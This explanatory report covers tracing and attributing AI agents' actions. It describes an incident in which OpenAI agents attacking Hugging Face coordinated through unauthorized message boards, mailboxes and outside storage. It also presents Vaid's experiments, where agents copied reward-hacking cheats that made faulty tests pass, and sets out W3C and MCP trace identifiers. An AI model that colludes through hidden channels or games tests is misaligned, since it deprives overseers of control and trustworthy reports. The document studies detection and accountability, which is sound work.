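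The order of events can wrongly suggest that one agent copied another. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox on the board and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent created a mailbox. The investigators think the second agent came up with the idea independently, because its reasoning describes the mailbox as a new convention and a response to the clutter on the board. The earliest clear copy they found came about eight hours after the second mailbox, when an agent inspected someone else's new mailbox and wrote that it would use the same convention.

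### When the graph shows too little

The investigators could study reads because OpenAI had the transcripts of both writers and readers. The owner of a shared environment often has much less information. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents also exchanged messages on a public German-language wiki for software developers. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) reconstructed the episode from outside, starting from the wiki's revision history.

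A revision history records successful edits but no reads. It can also make authorship look clearer than it is. The wiki stored the whole page after each edit, so Lütje had to isolate what each edit had added to avoid crediting the latest editor with everyone's text. The 14,591 archived revisions came from 14,277 different network addresses, so searching for an agent by address was nearly useless. The revisions and other records contain 3,103 user names, but Lütje estimates that only about 900 separate runs used them.

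The wiki's operator also published a request log, which filled part of the gap. Of the 1,140 names involved in coordination, 1,034 had requested pages before writing. Another 2,578 names neither saved a page nor opened an edit form. Some of these may have belonged to agents that only read pages, and a graph built from edits would omit them.

But the log records requests, not the wiki's responses, so it doesn't prove that the text arrived. It also doesn't prove that the text influenced the agent that requested it. Lütje looked at newcomers who later adopted the markers that agents used in their coordination posts, excluding those whose first page already had one. About 40% of them had requested other pages with markers before adopting them, compared with 32% of newcomers who never did. He first took this as evidence that the practice had spread through reading, then withdrew the claim. Agents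 inclined to use the markers might also have been more inclined to visit those pages.

Agents can also communicate in places the investigators do not examine. On OpenAI's package server, the agents used at least one other part of the cache and the descriptive fields of stored items. They also exchanged files through an outside storage service and Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorized communication that went through the package server. That figure does not cover the outside services, although the investigators' searches suggest these carried only a small share. If one missing exchange was the only link between two groups of agents, the graph will show them as unconnected.

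When several organizations are involved, investigators may not even know which places to search. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites. The volunteers could read the posts but could not tell which company had run the agents on most of the newly found sites.

Shared storage could be designed to record more of this as it happens. *MAP-Graph* (2026) proposes a shared memory in which each entry states its owner, who may see it, its source and the earlier entries it draws on. Wang and colleagues also propose recording when agents retrieve an item and what they later use it for. These designs suit storage that a company provides for its agents to share. They would probably not have covered OpenAI's package server or the wiki, because nobody had set those up as a memory for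 agents.

### Experiments that change what agents see

Even a complete record of reads doesn't rule out that agents acted alike because they were similar, rather than because one influenced another. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) showed that observations of a network generally cannot separate these two explanations without strong assumptions. Two friends may behave alike because one influenced the other, or because they became friends through a trait they already shared. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and many had similar tasks, so they could easily have had the same idea independently.

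*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) points out that a shared event can produce the same pattern as influence. When many of OpenAI's agents had their containers (the closed-off environments they worked in) reset at about the same time, several began building tools to monitor resets. Some may have copied others, but they all had the same problem to solve.

Researchers can separate these explanations by changing what agents see and keeping everything else the same. Abrahamsson and colleagues gave each agent a private store with the same commands as the shared one. With the shared store, the two agents that each held half of the calculation both submitted the right answer in 49 of 50 runs. With private stores, none of 50 pairs did. Another researcher independently built a second version of the experiment, in which the counts were 47 and 0. The agents therefore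 needed the shared store to succeed, whatever they had in common.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used the same approach to study whether cheating spreads. He ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. He counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

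In most experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. In teams that built up this record themselves, 94% of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. This comparison is not conclusive, because some problems may lead to more cheating than others, by both the agent and its teammates.

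Other experiments ruled that out by planting the record. Vaid gave agents records with no cheats, one, two or three, and compared how often they cheated:

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Each figure comes from 78 agents. Here the planted cheat caused the difference, apart from chance variation, because Vaid chose which agents saw it. He also kept the cheat and changed only the record's description of it. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Most agents still copied the cheat, perhaps because the record also showed them a way to pass the test.

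Vaid then placed a single cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Only the first cheater was planted, so this is weaker evidence of influence than the planted records. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid got a cleaner comparison by varying whether honest agents warned the others. After three rounds on the first problem, 30% of agents were cheating when there were no warnings, and 12% when there were.

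The size of the effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid did not test the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so his averages may not apply to it.

### From an average to a single act

Vaid's results indicate that about 96 of 100 gpt-5.6-luna agents would cheat after seeing an accepted cheat, and about 44 would cheat without seeing one. At most 44 of the 96 would therefore have cheated anyway, so at least 52, or 54%, would have cheated because of what they saw. For gpt-4.1, the same calculation gives at least 77 of 86, or 90%. These percentages apply to groups of agents working on Vaid's problems and do not show whether a particular cheater would have behaved honestly without the example.

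To learn more about one agent, an investigator could rerun it many times from just before it read the message, with and without the message, as the screening company could do with the wrong conviction. If the agent always took the same action without the message, the message was probably not needed. If it never took that action without the message but often did with it, that would be strong evidence that the message led to the action. Results in between would again give only a probability.

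Nobody outside OpenAI could run this test on most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. About 95% of them ran on an internal research model that Wijk and colleagues could not access. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

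## What happens to web trace identifiers at a company's edge

The four companies in the hiring example send web requests directly to one another in a chain, unlike agents that communicate through shared storage. Web tracing standards cover this kind of chain. Whether the employer's identifier reaches the court-data service depends on how each company treats identifiers from outside.

Engineers mostly use such tracing for microservices, small programs that each do one job and call one another over a network. Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan (2023) counted 18,500 active services at Meta, running as more than 12 million copies, on one day in December 2022 in *Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture*. X-Trace and Google's Dapper already sent identifiers along with requests, but each maker of tracing tools did this in its own way, which caused problems when a request moved between systems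 with different tools. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, therefore defined a common format in *Trace Context* (2021).

### The headers

Trace Context defines two headers, lines of information that travel with a web request. The main one is `traceparent`. The employer's request might carry this one:

```
traceparent: 00-7c1e5f0a93b24d68a0f4c2d7915be836-1f6a08d2c4b97e35-01
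```

The value is 55 characters long, including the hyphens between its four fields. The fields are hexadecimal numbers, in which each character (0–9 or a–f) represents four bits.

| Field | Length | Meaning | Employer's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| version | 2 characters | Version of the format | 00 |
| trace-id | 32 characters (16 bytes) | Identifier of the whole trace | 7c1e… |
| parent-id | 16 characters (8 bytes) | The caller's own identifier for this request, often called a span ID | 1f6a… |
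| trace-flags | 2 characters (8 bits) | On/off settings, of which this version defines only one, "sampled" | 01 |

W3C recommends a random trace-id. Two companies would practically never generate the same 16 random bytes, so the trace-id is a good key for joining their records. It doesn't identify anyone, and W3C forbids tracing tools from putting personal information in either header.

The sampled flag exists because most companies record only some requests, since recording all of them takes a lot of processing and storage. A value of 01 means the caller may have recorded its part of the trace. The receiver should consider this when deciding whether to record its own part, but it may decide differently.

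The second header, `tracestate`, is a list of up to 32 entries in which each tracing system records its own position in the trace. Unlike `traceparent`, an entry may include a customer ID before the tracing system's name, as in `emp42@northtrace`. An investigator could then ask Northtrace, a hypothetical tracing company, which customer has the ID `emp42`.

A separate standard, W3C's *Propagation format for distributed context* (2024), defines a `baggage` header for any other information that an application sends along. Software that follows the standard must pass on all of it, up to 64 entries and 8,192 bytes. The employer could add `rankingOrder=812`, its order number with the screening company. Staff at either company could look up this number in their ordinary business systems, which probably don't store trace-ids. But W3C intends the header mainly for systems within one trust boundary.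 It advises application owners to keep confidential information out of the header or to leave the header off requests that cross a boundary.

### One request through four companies

Suppose all four companies follow the standard and each records one span, though in practice each would record several. Each receiver keeps the trace-id, records the incoming parent-id as the parent of its own span, and puts its own span's identifier in the header it sends on.

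| Request | `traceparent` value |
|---|---|
| Employer to screening company | `00-7c1e5f0a93b24d68a0f4c2d7915be836-1f6a08d2c4b97e35-01` |
| Screening company to records company | `00-7c1e5f0a93b24d68a0f4c2d7915be836-a25d9e7043f1c86b-01` |
| Records company to court-data service | `00-7c1e5f0a93b24d68a0f4c2d7915be836-5b80e3f6d91a2c47-01` |

The court-data service calls nobody else, so it only records a span of its own, c93f…, with 5b80… as the parent. Together, the four logs give this tree:

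```
Trace 7c1e…
1f6a…  employer: requests a ranking
└─ a25d…  screening company: ranks the applicant
   └─ 5b80…  records company: searches by name and birth date
      └─ c93f…  court-data service: returns the case
```

The tree shows which query led to which ranking. The conviction would still be in the companies' other records, and the employer would have to connect the ranking to the rejection message.

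If each company's tracing system added an entry to `tracestate`, the court-data service would receive three entries, possibly with the customer numbers of the employer and the screening company. These entries could help an investigator if the records company had lost its own records. They would also give the court-data service clues about who the records company's customers are, and the records company may well want to keep that information from its supplier.

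### Where the trace can break

The records company has several options when the screening company's header arrives:

| What the records company does | What the court-data service receives | What an investigator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Continues the trace | The same trace-id and a new parent-id | The full tree |
| Forwards the header unchanged | The same trace-id and the screening company's parent-id | A tree in which the screening company seems to call the court-data service directly |
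| Restarts the trace | A new trace-id and a new parent-id | Two separate trees |
| Ignores the header and sends none | No header | Two separate trees, neither of which includes the records company |

W3C requires tracing tools that receive a `traceparent` header to send one on, and allows them to forward it unchanged. Proxies, which relay other programs' requests, typically do this, and a service that doesn't collect traces can too. The trace-id is then preserved, but the company that forwarded the header doesn't appear in the trace tree.

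A company can also strip the header at its firewall, before the request reaches the service. The service then receives a request with no trace and normally starts a new trace. According to Dapr's *W3C trace context overview*, Dapr, a toolkit for distributed applications, creates a trace ID if none arrives and otherwise passes on the one it received. From outside, stripping therefore looks the same as a restart. The difference matters later because, after stripping, the service never received the old identifier.

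Some traces restart by accident. Under W3C's rules, a receiver must ignore a header whose parent-id contains capital letters, and then create a new header. A programming mistake that produced such capitals at the screening company could therefore split every trace it sends, even if the records company wanted to continue them.

According to W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025), traces often break because a system along the way loses the context or restarts the trace. The charter gives no figure for how often this happens, within companies or between them.

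### Why companies reject outside identifiers

A trace-id is useful because it shows which requests belong together, but this also creates a privacy risk. A service that receives two requests with the same trace-id may learn something about who is behind them. Suppose the screening company searches for one applicant through two competing records companies, and both use the same court-data service. The court-data service could tell from the matching trace-ids that the two records companies share a customer.

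W3C calls such concerns "theoretical rather than practical". It still allows a service to restart traces to remove the risk completely, but asks tracing companies to keep restarts to a minimum. Doty (2020), following up a review by W3C's Privacy Interest Group, objected that the risks seem entirely feasible. He also found the advice on `tracestate` contradictory, because it lets privacy-conscious companies remove entries and then tells them not to change the header. W3C kept both passages when it republished the standard in 2021. Doty has the better argument on feasibility, because the court-data service would only have to compare two values it already receives.

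The security risks come from hostile or careless callers, which could set the sampled flag on every request. A receiver that always obeyed the flag would record everything from such a caller, which could overload the receiver's systems or run up a large bill with its tracing provider. One sampling policy that Huye and colleagues describe records 0.01% of requests. A service with that policy would record 10,000 times as much from that caller if it obeyed the flag.

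A caller could also reuse one trace-id for many unrelated requests, which would merge them into a single useless trace. Nothing in the header prevents this. It contains no signature, and anyone who has seen a trace-id can copy it, which also limits the trace-id's value as evidence. If the screening company denied ordering the search, a matching trace-id in the records company's log would be some evidence that it had, but the access key used for the request would be better proof.

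Sending the headers out has risks too. The `tracestate` header may reveal which version of a monitoring program the caller runs, which could help an attacker. W3C advises application owners to keep confidential information out of `tracestate` or leave it off requests to external systems. The screening company could follow this advice and still send `traceparent`, but a firewall rule that removes all tracing headers from outgoing requests may be simpler to maintain.

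*Application instrumentation recommendations*, from the monitoring software maker Splunk, also tells customers not to accept tracing values from clients outside the service's trust boundary, because outsiders could use them to influence how the monitoring behaves. It suggests dropping the headers at the firewall or configuring the tracing software to ignore them. But it also notes that OpenTelemetry-compatible libraries handle both Trace Context and Baggage by default. A company that keeps the default settings will therefore probably continue its customers' traces, but following the security advice will break them.

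As a compromise, W3C suggests treating authenticated callers differently from unknown ones. The records company can identify the screening company by its account. It could continue traces from account holders, limit how much it records for each of them, and discard headers from everyone else. If a customer abused the arrangement, the records company would know whom to block. This deals with most of the security problem, but the court-data service could still compare trace-ids, so the records company might still want to restart the trace on its outgoing requests.

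### Joining the two halves

Suppose the records company restarts the trace and creates the trace-id e2094bd7f6581ca39d70b3e84f16a52c. The tree falls into two parts:

```
Trace 7c1e…
1f6a…  employer: requests a ranking
└─ a25d…  screening company: ranks the applicant

Trace e209…
5b80…  records company: searches by name and birth date
└─ c93f…  court-data service: returns the case
```

Each part looks like a complete trace. The records company's span has no parent, like the first span of any new request. An investigator who searches the court-data service's log for 7c1e… will find nothing, and cannot tell from that whether the service was uninvolved or another company restarted the trace.

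The records company could prevent this with a span link, a reference from a span in one trace to a span in another. Meta's tracing system uses a similar method for work that continues after a service has replied, such as copying data. Huye and colleagues explain that Meta may record such work as a separate trace with a link back to the original one. In the hiring example, the link would go on the first span of the new trace:

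```
Trace e209…
5b80…  records company: searches by name and birth date
│      link: trace 7c1e…, span a25d…
└─ c93f…  court-data service: returns the case
```

The records company would keep control of its own identifiers and sampling, and the court-data service would never see the employer's trace-id. Someone with access to the records company's traces could still connect the employer's half of the trace to the court-data service's half.

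A span link is lost if the records company does not record the span, and with sampling it will not record most spans. It could instead store the old and new identifiers for every request in a separate table. Two trace-ids and two span identifiers take 48 bytes, so a company that handles a million searches a day would need 48 megabytes a day, or about 17.5 gigabytes a year, plus some space for times and an index. This is very little for a company of that size, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The records company may see no benefit in storing data that mostly helps other companies' investigators.

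Who can store the pair depends on where the identifier changed:

- If the records company's tracing software restarted the trace, that software had both identifiers and could have saved them.
- If the records company's firewall stripped the header, only the firewall had the old identifier. It would have to log the identifier along with something that the service also logs, such as a request number.
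- If the screening company created a new trace-id for its outgoing request, the screening company has the pair.
- If the screening company sent no header, there is no pair to store. An investigator would need another reference that both companies recorded, such as a search number.

The records company could also return its new trace-id with the search results. The screening company would then have the pair as well, and would no longer depend on the records company to preserve it.

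If every receiver restarted the trace, the applicant's case would be split into four traces, and an investigator would need three pairs from three different companies. The investigator would still have to search step by step, as with ordinary handover records, and one company's refusal would still end the search. But tracing software could store the pairs automatically in a common format, which is an advantage over reference numbers.

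The companies would also have to keep the pairs, and the records they point to, long enough for someone to discover an error. Meta kept the traces in Huye and colleagues' study for 30 days. An applicant rejected without explanation could easily take longer than that to find out about a wrong conviction.

### Gaps within one company

Even if every company continued the trace, sampling would leave large gaps. The sparse sampling that Sigelman and colleagues describe works well for finding slow services, because a problem that affects many requests shows up in the sample. But investigating one applicant's rejection requires the record of that request, which may not have been sampled.

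A complete trace is even less likely when several companies sample separately. If each of the four companies recorded 1% of requests at random, the chance that all four recorded the same request would be 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. If the other three followed the employer's sampled flag, the chance would rise to 1%, which would still leave 99 of 100 applicants without a trace. W3C notes that some tracing systems wait to see the result of a request before deciding whether to keep its trace. Waiting would not have helped the applicant, because returning the wrong person's conviction produces no error. For decisions like this one, the companies would have to record every request.

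Huye and colleagues measured what gets lost at a company with its own tracing system and control over all the services involved. They studied 6.5 million traces from 21 December 2022, about 0.5% of those that Meta collected that day. The traces came from three sampling policies for important functions:

| Function | Sampling | Traces in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Managing advertisements | 0.01% of requests, up to 65 traces a second | 3.2 million |
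| Loading the notifications tab | Adjusted to record about 1 trace a second | 87,000 |
| Ranking items such as posts in a feed | Adjusted to record about 25 traces a second | 3.3 million |

The ranking traces always lack their beginning, because recording starts at the ranking service and misses the services that call it. Many traces also lack their end, because some services limited how much they recorded, some had no tracing code, and some records went missing. If the caller had recorded sending a request, Meta's software added a placeholder for the missing service. Some placeholders stood for known databases, which are usually the last step, but for most placeholders the researchers could not reconstruct what happened next.

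Longer paths were affected most. Among the ranking traces, 80% of the paths that reached a third level of calls ended there in a placeholder, and none of these placeholders was a known database. Most ranking traces were unaffected because they had fewer levels, but the hiring example has four levels. The 80% figure comes from one function at one company, so it cannot predict how the hiring companies would do. But it does show that a shared tracing system and a single owner are not enough to make traces complete. The researchers also chose functions whose services were likely to pass on identifiers correctly, so less important services may do worse.

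Traces can be wrong as well as incomplete. Tufts University's DOCC Lab examined datasets of traces from the Chinese company Alibaba and found that some traces had inconsistent records. By discarding those, the lab could accurately reconstruct 58% of the traces in the 2021 dataset and 86% in the 2022 dataset. Its repair method, Casper, raised these shares to 84% and 99%. Casper used the whole dataset, however, and an investigator with only one company's part of a trace would have much less information.

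### Level 2 and Level 3

W3C is working on newer versions of Trace Context, called levels. Level 2 adds a second flag, which the company that starts a trace sets to declare that at least the last 7 bytes of the trace-id are random. *Trace Context Level 3*, an unfinished W3C draft, notes that this helps receivers with sampling. For example, all four hiring companies could treat these bytes as a number and record a request only if the number falls in the lowest 1% of its range. They would then all record the same requests without having to follow one another's sampled flags. If the court-data service recorded the lowest 5% instead, its records would include every request the others recorded.

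A hostile caller could exploit this method by choosing low numbers to force the others to record its requests. A restart also creates a new trace-id, so the companies on either side of it would again select different requests.

Level 2 could also make it easier to join traces after a restart. W3C's charter calls for a way to return trace context in responses, which the records company would need to send its new trace-id back in a standard form. Returning trace context to web browsers raises another privacy problem. In W3C TAG's *Distributed Tracing WG* (2021), a review of the Baggage standard, a commenter relayed a concern from the Chromium browser's security and privacy review. If a browser sent a trace identifier back to a server, the identifier would be "cookie-equivalent", meaning that websites could use it to recognize visitors, as they do with cookies. The charter requires Level 2 to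 include protections against this kind of tracking.

Progress has been slow. The first version became a Recommendation, W3C's term for a finished standard, in February 2020, according to W3C's *Trace Context publication history*. The latest published text of Level 2 is a draft from March 2024, at the stage before a Recommendation. In its August 2025 charter, the group planned to finish Level 2 by the end of that year. In April 2026, however, W3C's weekly summary of the group's work listed a newly closed issue, about the random part of the trace-id, that was still labeled for transfer to Level 2. Baggage has also been at the stage before a Recommendation since May 2024, and the group expected to finish it by mid-2026. The charter runs until August 2027 and does not commit the group to delivering Level 3.

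## Passing trace identifiers between AI agents and outside tools

W3C's headers travel with web requests, but some tools run as programs on the same computer as the AI agent and exchange text with it directly. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) supports both kinds of connection, so its developers needed to put trace identifiers somewhere that works for both.

### A tool call as a message

In MCP's terms, the agent's software is the client and the tool server is the server. They exchange messages in JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the screening company's client could request the criminal-records search with this message about an invented applicant:

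```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_criminal_records",
    "arguments": {
      "name": "Jordan Reyes",
      "birth_date": "1988-04-17"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "traceparent": "00-7c1e5f0a93b24d68a0f4c2d7915be836-a25d9e7043f1c86b-01"
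    }
  }
}
```

The `arguments` field holds the inputs the model wrote, and `_meta` holds information about the message itself. The `traceparent` value is the one the screening company sent as a web header in the earlier example.

An MCP server must return a request's `id` with its answer so the client can match the two. This number is a poor key for matching records across logs, because a client may reuse it after receiving the answer and other clients may be using the same number at the same time. The connection doesn't identify a task either, since a client may send unrelated requests over it. Clients should state the name and version of their software, but MCP doesn't verify these, and many companies may use the same software.

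### Why web headers are not enough

A connection to a local program has no headers. On the web, headers can cause trouble when several calls share a connection. IBM's *OpenTelemetry Integration*, the documentation of a gateway that relays MCP messages, explains that the gateway's MCP software sets the headers only once, when it opens a connection. If several applicants' searches shared that connection, the first applicant's trace-id would go out with every later search. Putting the identifier inside each message avoids both problems.

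Developers were already putting trace identifiers inside messages in 2025, but not always in the same place. MCP's official C# software kit first put them directly in `params`. According to a change record on GitHub, the kit then moved them to `_meta`, and the applications at both ends had to update to keep their traces connected.

In *Document OpenTelemetry Trace Context Propagation Conventions* (SEP-414), Cole (2025) proposed that MCP reserve the names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` in `_meta` for W3C's formats. Most of MCP's other reserved names start with a prefix, as `io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion` does, and Cole warned that traces would break if some developers added one to `traceparent` as well. The specification dated 28 July 2026 includes the rule, and the changelog lists it under "Minor changes" (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

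### What the specification requires

A server must reject a request that lacks the protocol version or the client's capabilities, but the trace fields are optional. If a client sends them, they must follow W3C's formats, but the server does not have to record them or pass them to the next company. The screening company could comply fully with MCP without giving the records company any identifier. If it did send one, the records company could drop it for the same reasons that companies strip web headers. Cole's proposal leaves this choice to developers. Its security section notes only that the fields may include identifiers and refers developers to their existing rules for handling data.

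The same release sets stricter rules for routing. Web requests must now repeat the method and the tool's name in headers so that a gateway can route them without reading the message (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Servers reject requests whose headers don't match the message.

Another proposal, SEP-2028, would build on SEP-414 by copying `_meta` values into web headers, according to Cole. Monitoring tools that read only headers could then find the trace-id. But a firewall that strips tracing headers could remove this copy, and the proposal would not help with local connections.

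### What the software kits do

Developers usually build on a ready-made kit instead of writing MCP messages themselves, so the kit's defaults largely decide whether an identifier travels.

Version 2 of the official Python kit creates a span for every message a server receives, according to Model Context Protocol's *OpenTelemetry*. If the client also uses the kit, the client adds its trace context to the request, and the server's span becomes a child of the client's span. *Add basic OpenTelemetry tracing for client and server requests* (Kludex, 2026) describes a test in which the two spans had the same trace-id.

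However, nobody collects these spans until the operator installs further tracing software. Kludex notes that without this software, the kit also writes no identifiers into outgoing requests. If the screening company has not set up tracing, the records company receives no identifier, even though both use the kit.

The C# kit also passes on trace context and, according to a proposal on GitHub, tracks how it handles each message. The Ruby and PHP kits leave more of the work to developers. The Ruby kit hands the three fields to the server's code unchanged. Developers then have to add the fields to outgoing requests and, according to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, connect a tracing library themselves. The PHP kit passes on the values unchanged even if they are malformed because, as Hertel explains in *RequestMeta*, the tracing software is responsible for interpreting them.

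A server may not be able to detect tracing problems on the client's side. Strands Agents, a kit for building agents, adds trace context to outgoing tool calls. If this fails, it logs the error and makes the call anyway. That is sensible for the user, who wants the tool to work, but the company running the server would see an ordinary request and couldn't tell that an identifier was missing.

Some operators may not want a joined trace. Langfuse's *MCP Tracing*, the documentation of a tracing product, describes separate client and server traces as the default and calls them useful when different teams manage the two sides. Different companies have even more reason to keep their traces separate.

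#### What an AI span contains

OpenTelemetry publishes conventions for naming the information in AI spans, so that different tools can read it. The Python kit follows them for tool calls. Its span for the records search would contain:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Span name | `tools/call search_criminal_records` |
| `mcp.method.name` | `tools/call` |
| `mcp.protocol.version` | `2026-07-28` |
| `jsonrpc.request.id` | 2 |
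| `gen_ai.operation.name` | `execute_tool` |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | `search_criminal_records` |

The applicant's name and the conviction are not in the span, and its status would again show no error.

The names may still change. Greptime (2026), a database company, reported in May that the conventions for AI and MCP were still in development, with no public date for a stable version. OpenObserve, which makes monitoring software, warns developers not to use `mcp.tool.name`, a plausible name that the conventions do not define. An investigator looking for the same tool in two companies' spans may therefore have to search under several names.

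### What gateways do to the fields

Many companies put a gateway between their agents and outside tools to control access and keep logs. IBM's gateway, ContextForge, continues the trace by reading the `traceparent` header of an incoming request, adding its own spans and sending a `traceparent` header on to the tool server. But a server that checks only `_meta` for the identifier could miss a copy sent as a header. The PHP kit checks both places and uses the value in `_meta` if the two differ.

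ContextForge can also reuse open connections, which IBM says is 10 to 20 times faster. It sends no trace fields over reused connections, because the first request's identifier would carry over to unrelated requests. IBM recommends turning reuse off if traces need to reach the tool server. A code sample on the same page reuses connections only when no trace is active, so whether trace fields are lost may depend on how a company has set up the gateway.

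The gateway accepts only `baggage` entries that its operator has listed, and by default it does not forward them to outside servers, so that customer and user details stay inside the company. If the employer's order number, 812, reached the gateway as baggage, the gateway would forward the trace-id to the tool server but not the order number.

A gateway that reads only headers misses the trace fields that clients put in `_meta`. A user asked on GitHub for Kong's gateway to read these fields so that traces would continue through it. Cole lists Envoy AI Gateway among the software that already uses the `_meta` convention.

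### Other agent protocols

The Agent Client Protocol (ACP), which connects code editors to coding agents, uses the same three names in its `_meta` field. Cole proposed this in *Meta Field Propagation Conventions* so that the same tracing tools would work with both protocols. ACP's wording is looser than MCP's. Developers "SHOULD" reserve the names, and clients "may" send identifiers. Cole, under the user name codefromthecrypt (2025), explained that "SHOULD" lets developers adopt the convention without a new version of the protocol.

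The employer's agent could use Agent2Agent (A2A) to reach the screening company. A2A runs over the web, so its messages can carry W3C's ordinary headers. The receiving agent also gives each task an identifier and returns it to the caller. Both companies could log that identifier and use it to match their records, even if one of them restarted the trace.

### The model between one call and the next

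Even if every company passes on the identifier and records every request, the trace won't show which tool results the screening company's agent used for each later call. In an ordinary program, a developer can find these connections by reading the code. But an agent's software adds each tool's result to the model's input text, and the model reads all of that text before writing its next call. The software then attaches the identifier of the operation in progress to that call, regardless of which results the model used.

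If the screening AI makes three checks and then calls a tool to submit its ranking, the screening company's spans could look like this:

```
screening company: ranks the applicant
├─ tools/call search_criminal_records
├─ tools/call verify_employment
├─ tools/call check_license
└─ tools/call submit_ranking
```

The tree shows that all three checks finished before the AI submitted the ranking, but not which of them led to the applicant's low rank. If the AI had found the conviction a month earlier and saved it in memory, the search would not be in this trace.

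Wang and colleagues also distinguish what influenced an action from what supported it. The conviction may have caused the low ranking but did not justify it, because the conviction was someone else's. They found that none of the 26 benchmarks and datasets they catalogued tests whether a system can recover the whole chain of such links.

### Matching answers to later calls

Some systems, such as PROV-AGENT, record the links between an agent's steps while it runs, which requires changes to the agent's software. *AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) tries to infer the links afterwards from ordinary logs.

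Their program takes each tool's answer, *e*, and collects a set of keys, *K*(*e*), such as file names, web addresses and storage identifiers. It then searches the arguments of later calls for those keys. It links the answer from call *j* to call *i* if two conditions hold:

1. *j* < *i*, so the answer came first.
2. *K*(*e*ⱼ) ∩ refs(args*ᵢ*) ≠ ∅, so the later call refers to at least one key from the answer.

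If the criminal-records search returned a case number and the screening AI included it when submitting the ranking, the program would link the two calls. The program would have no exact key to match if the AI wrote only "criminal history: yes".

For such cases the program also looks for weaker evidence, such as shared values or search terms, and stores the matches as candidates. A language model then reviews the draft graph and proposes changes, and the program rejects any that refer to a missing item or put an effect before its cause. Users can tell which links came from exact keys, which from weaker matches and which from the model. Weak matches would not help much in the hiring example, because the applicant's name probably appears in all three answers and in the ranking.

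Wu and colleagues tried the program on a physics problem that an agent had solved with a series of calculations. The graph showed that one intermediate result had gone into two later calculations, which was hard to see in the log. To measure accuracy, the team marked 234 correct links by hand in 10 traces. The team calls the preliminary results promising but has not published accuracy figures. Even a correct link shows only that the model repeated a value, which may not have affected its decision.

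### Matching calls to what the computer did

An agent's log can also be wrong about what happened after a call. A command in the log may never have run, or it may have started other programs that don't appear in the log. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) combines the agent's log with the operating system's evidence of running programs, changed files and network connections.

To link a command to a running program, the system looks for programs that fit the command and started within a set time after it, three seconds by default. It makes a link only if exactly one program fits, because a wrong link could blame one agent for what another did. It labels each link as inferred and does not present it as proof of cause.

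In tests with constructed logs, the system declined to link a command to any program when there were several possible matches, as intended, while a version that always chose the nearest program made false links. But when Wong and Chen removed the correct program from the evidence and left one wrong program as a possible match, the system could link the command to that program. A much simpler rule did equally well on these tests, so the tests do not show that the full matching method is worth its complexity.

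Missing evidence is a realistic problem, because the standard version of the system checks for running programs only at intervals. Wong and Chen ran short programs 30 times for each combination of running time and interval:

| Typical running time | Interval between checks | Times detected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 milliseconds | 20 milliseconds | 18 of 30 |
| 16 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds | 0 of 30 |
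| 61 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds | 21 of 30 |
| 263 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds | 13 of 30 |
| 513 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds | 30 of 30 |

Monitoring also increased running time, by a median of 62.3% for the longest of three test jobs and 408.8% for the shortest. An operator might accept this slowdown during an investigation, but probably not for every applicant.

Wong and Chen also monitored one real run of several agents with a language model on the same Linux computer. The system correctly matched all three of the agents' references to the program they ran in, but it cannot follow a call to another company's computer. In the hiring example, it could show that the screening company's machine had connected to the records company, but not what the records company did with the request.

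### Can anyone rebuild an agent's reasons?

*ExecWeave* concerns what happened after a call, while *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) concerns why the agent made it. Vispute and Kadam argue that saved state (the message history and the record of tool calls) is generally not enough to reconstruct an agent's reasons faithfully in a form that people can compare across runs.

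Their best argument is that different reasons can lead to the same record. In their example, an agent investigating a database failure checks the program that accepts connections. It does so in one run because it plans to check every part of the system in order, and in another because it noticed a clue in an error message. Both runs contain the same call and answer. The model's written response may give the real reason, leave it out, or give a plausible but false one.

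Vispute and Kadam add that an agent's interpretation of an answer, and its resulting change of plan, may appear in many different wordings or not at all. This argument is weaker because it is partly about how hard it is to extract information from text, and better language models may make that easier. They do not claim that rebuilding reasons is logically impossible.

Vispute and Kadam's remedy is to have the agent fill in a fixed form at every step, stating why it is acting, what it concluded from the answer and how that changes its plan. This makes the records easy to compare, but they are still self-reports, which the researchers acknowledge can be wrong.

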